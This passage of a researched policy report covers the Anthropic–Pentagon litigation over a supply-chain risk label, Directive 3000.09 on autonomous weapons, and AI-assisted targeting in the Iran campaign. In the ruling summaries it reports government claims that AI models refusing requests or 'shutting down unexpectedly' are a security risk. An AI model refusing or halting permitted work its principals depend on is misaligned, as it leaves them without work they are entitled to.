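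Whether a company should impose such a limit is a separate question. Congress could bind every agency and supplier by law, while Anthropic's refusal binds only Anthropic. Anthropic's best answer is that Congress hasn't acted and that nobody has to sell a tool for a purpose they think is wrong. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the department, accepts part of this. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he writes that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a "mission-critical" supplier that stays in the system while reserving control over lawful uses.

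### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic had to bring two cases because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 act to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April, that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning, which weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war. In the other case, Lin had blocked the government's measures in March, and she issued a full ruling on them in August.

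| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 2018 act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

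Lin held that § 3252 concerns covert acts and hacking, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly and stubbornly insisting on contract terms. She also found serious faults in how the department reached its decision. Michael wrote the four-page risk assessment himself while he was negotiating with Anthropic, and dated it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The department's rules assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. The law required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he named none in his letters. The government conceded that he had no legal basis for barring contractors from all business with Anthropic.

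Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the department's conclusion under the broader wording of the 2018 act. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", Reuters reports. The majority also accepted that the department could notify Anthropic promptly after the exclusion and hear its objections then, while Lin held that the Constitution required a hearing first.

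Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In Constantin's summary, she argued that the act covers suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it, and that its history concerns hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Henderson's reading seems more natural because "otherwise manipulate" ends a list of hostile acts. The majority can reply that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, even though an existing law already said "an adversary".

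Differences in wording can explain why the courts disagreed about the statutes, but not why they disagreed about free speech. Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, citing Hegseth's complaint about the company's "arrogance" and Michael's claim that the risk had grown as it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the appeals court because it tied the designation to that term and to a deadline, but Michael's memo listed the company's publicity among his reasons, which supports Lin. Both motives probably influenced the decision, and under Lin's approach the government had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly.

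For now, the department may exclude Claude from its own information systems and from its contractors' work on them, but Lin's order blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without requiring any evidence of hostility or bad motive. The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant a rehearing. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which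 the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

### What other suppliers can still refuse

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei described the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". His verdict is weak evidence of what OpenAI obtained, because he was describing a rival's contract at the worst moment of his own negotiations. The eight companies that agreed in May to put their AI on classified networks, including OpenAI and Google, also signed after Hegseth had ordered the lawful-use clause.

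A supplier's written limit adds something to existing law and policy only if it would still bind the department after a change in the department's policy. A promise to follow the law adds nothing, and a promise to follow the department's policy on autonomous weapons lasts only as long as that policy does. A promise to keep following today's policy even after it changes would add something, but it would also prohibit a use that had become lawful under the department's own rules. Hegseth's clause is meant to prevent such prohibitions, so a contract that follows his order in full can't contain a ban like either of Anthropic's.

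Suppliers may have more room to limit use through the technology itself. They can train a model to refuse certain requests before they deliver it, or sell the government a separate version. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* raises the second option for contractors whose usual safeguards conflict with the clause. But the D.C. Circuit counted Claude's built-in restrictions as evidence of a security risk, and every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The government has also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Another supplier in a dispute with the department could therefore face the same designation. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling leaves contractors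 uncertain about what counts as a risk.

The department has largely replaced Claude. Constantin reports that Michael said in September that the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers. Anthropic has kept its model out of uses it objects to, but whether the department can use other companies' models for those purposes now depends on the law, the department's policy and what those companies are willing to refuse.

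## Human judgment over force under Directive 3000.09

For weapons, the department's main policy is Directive 3000.09, which Kathleen Hicks reissued in January 2023, seven months before she set up Task Force Lima. It sets conditions on how the military designs, tests, approves and uses autonomous weapons, but does not ban them or require a person to approve every strike. Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

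### The 2023 rules

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

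If a crew picks out one column of enemy tanks and fires missiles that steer themselves to it, the missiles are semi-autonomous. If the crew instead sends a drone to destroy any tank of a certain model that it finds in a valley, the drone is autonomous, because a tank model is a general class of target, not a specific group.

Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2012 original used the same phrase, and neither version defines "appropriate". A commander can exercise judgment in advance by deciding where, when and against what to release a weapon, so nobody has to approve each shot. If the weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or receive further instructions.

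This flexibility makes sense because a ship's crew facing twenty incoming missiles can't deliberate over each one. But nobody has defined the standard, so it is hard to show that anyone has broken it. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and accountability concerns about these weapons.

The rules on testing are more specific. Weapons must go through realistic trials against an adversary who adapts, and must be tested again after later changes. In 2012, testing was meant to "ensure" that weapons met the department's requirements. Hicks's version requires "sufficient confidence", a lower standard but one that more accurately reflects what testing can establish.

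Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The first reviewers are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In the second review, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is also in charge of speeding up the department's use of AI.

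Several kinds of weapon do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects and not people;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

The deputy secretary can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver does not cover the rules on testing and human judgment, but the directive does not limit how long the waiver can last.

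### Orders to change the directive

In his June 2026 memorandum, Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told him to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether Hegseth has issued the update, so the 2023 rules may no longer be in force.

Trump's instructions leave room for a looser standard. The White House text calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" but does not mention human judgment. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon with the proper authority respects the chain of command, even if nobody approves its targets. Trump also required AI to be controllable, which he defined as the ability to monitor and correct a system, and that could mean stepping in after a mistake.

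Hegseth's January strategy memo may affect Directive 3000.09 less directly. Its public text does not mention the directive, but the Department of War uses the memo to order the CDAO to bring "all existing AI policy guidance" into line with the strategy. The directive belongs to the under secretary for policy and is as much a weapons policy as an AI policy, so officials could argue either way about whether the order covers it.

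The order almost certainly covers the department's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which the directive requires any AI in a weapon to comply with. If the CDAO rewrote the Pathway to fit Hegseth's view of responsible AI, the rules for weapons would change without anyone editing the directive.

### One language model in three roles

Suppose an intelligence staff has 400 reports about mobile missile launchers. In the first case, a language model summarizes the reports. In the second, it ranks 40 possible launchers and an officer approves the ones to strike. In the third, it is part of a drone that searches an area, chooses launchers and attacks them.

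| What the model does | Likely status | Rules on human judgment and testing | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizes reports | Not a weapon system | Don't apply | No |
| Ranks targets in separate planning software | Probably not a weapon system | Probably don't apply | No |
| Ranks targets as a built-in function of a weapon | Part of a semi-autonomous weapon | Apply | No |
| Selects and engages targets once activated | Part of an autonomous weapon | Apply | Yes, unless exempt or waived |

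The summaries fall outside the directive because it excludes "systems that are not weapon systems". Hicks's version added that exclusion to those in the 2012 original. The summaries could still affect who dies, because if the model leaves out a report that a launcher is parked beside a clinic, the officer may never learn that the clinic is there.

The officer must still obey the law of war, and the department's five ethical principles, adopted in 2020, cover all its AI. One calls for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses. But the principles do not require three senior officials to approve the software.

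Target-ranking software is harder to classify because its status depends on how the department packages it. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as "cuing potential targets to operators", as long as an operator keeps control over which targets to engage. If a contractor builds the ranking into a launcher, the launcher needs realistic testing and an interface that its operators understand. If the contractor sells the same ranking as planning software, the department can treat it as decision support and apply neither requirement, even though the officer's screen might look identical in both cases.

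The drone must meet every requirement, and a language model would make some of them difficult. The directive calls for technology that is "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", but Task Force Lima had listed poor explainability among generative AI's faults. A new model could also require a new senior review if its algorithms differed substantially from the approved ones. Hegseth's aim of deploying the latest models within 30 days is reasonable for software that summarizes reports but would be a poor fit for a weapon that needs testing after each change.

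An AI agent that chose and attacked enemy computer networks by itself would escape all these rules, because the directive excludes autonomous cyber capabilities.

### What officials have disclosed about Iran

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, collects statements from officials confirming that AI sped up Operation Epic Fury. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI had helped shorten tasks from hours or days to seconds. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, said it had cut the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. His example concerns protecting aircrews, where a false warning may lead to a detour rather than the civilian deaths that a false target may cause.

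Most accounts of particular commercial models come from journalists and analysts. Brennan writes that Palantir's Maven Smart System combined intelligence to identify and prioritize targets, with Anthropic's Claude as "an additional reasoning layer". If this is right, Claude was doing something close to the ranking in the second version of the example. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would not obviously have covered this use, since people still approved the strikes.

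In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, similarly said the department had used AI decision support for strike planning in Iran. He said planners now ask it what to attack, which weapons to use and how to build the kill chains.

Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command uses Maven, and that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a "program of record", which gives it stable funding.

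The scale of the bombing has attracted much of the attention. According to Brennan, Central Command counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, thanks in part to AI. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but officers could have had longer to consider each one, because militaries prepare many targets before a war starts and teams work in parallel. If 50 teams had shared the work equally (an invented number), each would have had 72 minutes per target. We can't tell from the totals alone whether people checked the targets properly.

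### Agent Network and the new targeting doctrine

Agent Network, the strategy's project for battle management and decision support, could move more of this work to AI. It covers everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", so an agent could find a launcher, check the sighting against other reports, choose a weapon and prepare the order.

Hegseth did not specify at what stage a person would be involved. "Execution" might mean sending an order that an officer has already approved, in which case the department could still call the agent decision support. If the agent chose the target and released the weapon, it would be part of an autonomous weapon system and would need the senior review. The term "decision support" in the project's description does not determine which rules apply.

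The department's targeting doctrine may be changing in the same direction. Citing Bloomberg's account of internal documents, Amoussou (2026) reports in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* that the department approved a revision in April but did not publish it. Under the existing rules, a person starts each action. Under the revision, AI could start some steps while a person supervises. A representative of the Joint Chiefs told Bloomberg that the revision had been in progress for several years and drew on lessons from past operations.

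### How much a human approval is worth

If the officer in the example approves all 40 launchers in ten minutes, the record will list 40 human decisions, even though the officer may have done little more than accept the software's recommendations. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendations too readily, is the main objection to relying on human approval as a safeguard.

Witnesses similarly told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Clark's account suggests how approval could fall short. In conventional planning, many people with different expertise check one another's work. An AI system may consider the same factors, but Clark says it is almost impossible to find out how it reached its answer.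 An officer who receives only the answer has less to check it against.

This is expert opinion and does not measure how officers behaved in Iran. The worst known incident, the strike on a school in Minab, does not provide that evidence either. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. That is a reason to investigate, but it does not establish that AI chose the school or that an officer trusted a machine too much.

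The department responds that people remain in charge. Amoussou reports that a defense official told Bloomberg the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders keep control of every engagement. A Global Security Review commentary defends current practice more fully, arguing that analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the strike and commanders make the final decision, so a mistake has to get past several independent checks.

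The directive's requirement for human judgment over the use of force addresses the fear that machines are choosing whom to kill on their own. It addresses automation bias less well, because that problem concerns how carefully people decide. An analyst, a lawyer and a commander who rely on the same AI summary may also all make the same mistake.

The department could test this in an exercise by slipping known false targets into the recommendations, counting how many the officers reject, and comparing that count with the count for a staff working without AI. The result might favor AI, because tired people miss things too, and software that gathers evidence in seconds leaves more time to weigh it. Much depends on whether commanders use that time to check targets or to strike more of them.

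CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends using AI decision support in command centers during real operations, partly to build a community of experienced users. With practice, users might learn when to distrust the software, but they might also grow too comfortable with it. Recording which recommendations they reject, and whether they were right to, would help show which is happening.

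### The fight over the definitions

Trump's order to update the directive reopened the question of what counts as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the AI-enabled kill chain, meaning the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, should count as a weapon system in its own right. The directive would then treat ranking targets in planning software the same way as ranking them inside a launcher. But the department would need to define the category carefully, or senior officials might end up reviewing every mapping tool.

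Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favors updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

Other critics worried about what a quick rewrite might remove. A week after Trump's order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Hegseth in a letter how the department would limit the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment over force.

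The House Armed Services Committee addressed decision support more directly in its draft of the 2027 defense bill. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the committee would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. The draft mentions operational planning, target development and engagement recommendations. It would therefore cover the software that ranks launchers, and perhaps the summaries if they materially influenced a strike. Clark called this a "big change". Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general and former chief information officer, supported congressional oversight but warned that it would be hard to loosen the restrictions quickly enough as AI improved.

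The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own draft on 10 June. The draft would write the directive's human-judgment standard and review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It keeps the vague phrase "appropriate levels" but adds practical requirements. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also create a database of failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

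These changes would make the rules harder to set aside, since Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could not waive a law unless Congress allowed it to. Enforcement might still be weak, because the committee would have the department's operational test office check that the weapons work as expected, and the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

The committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Each draft still had to pass its own chamber, and the House and Senate would then have to agree on a single text.

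The department is preparing to use many more of these weapons. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and a memo two months later set a target for it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.
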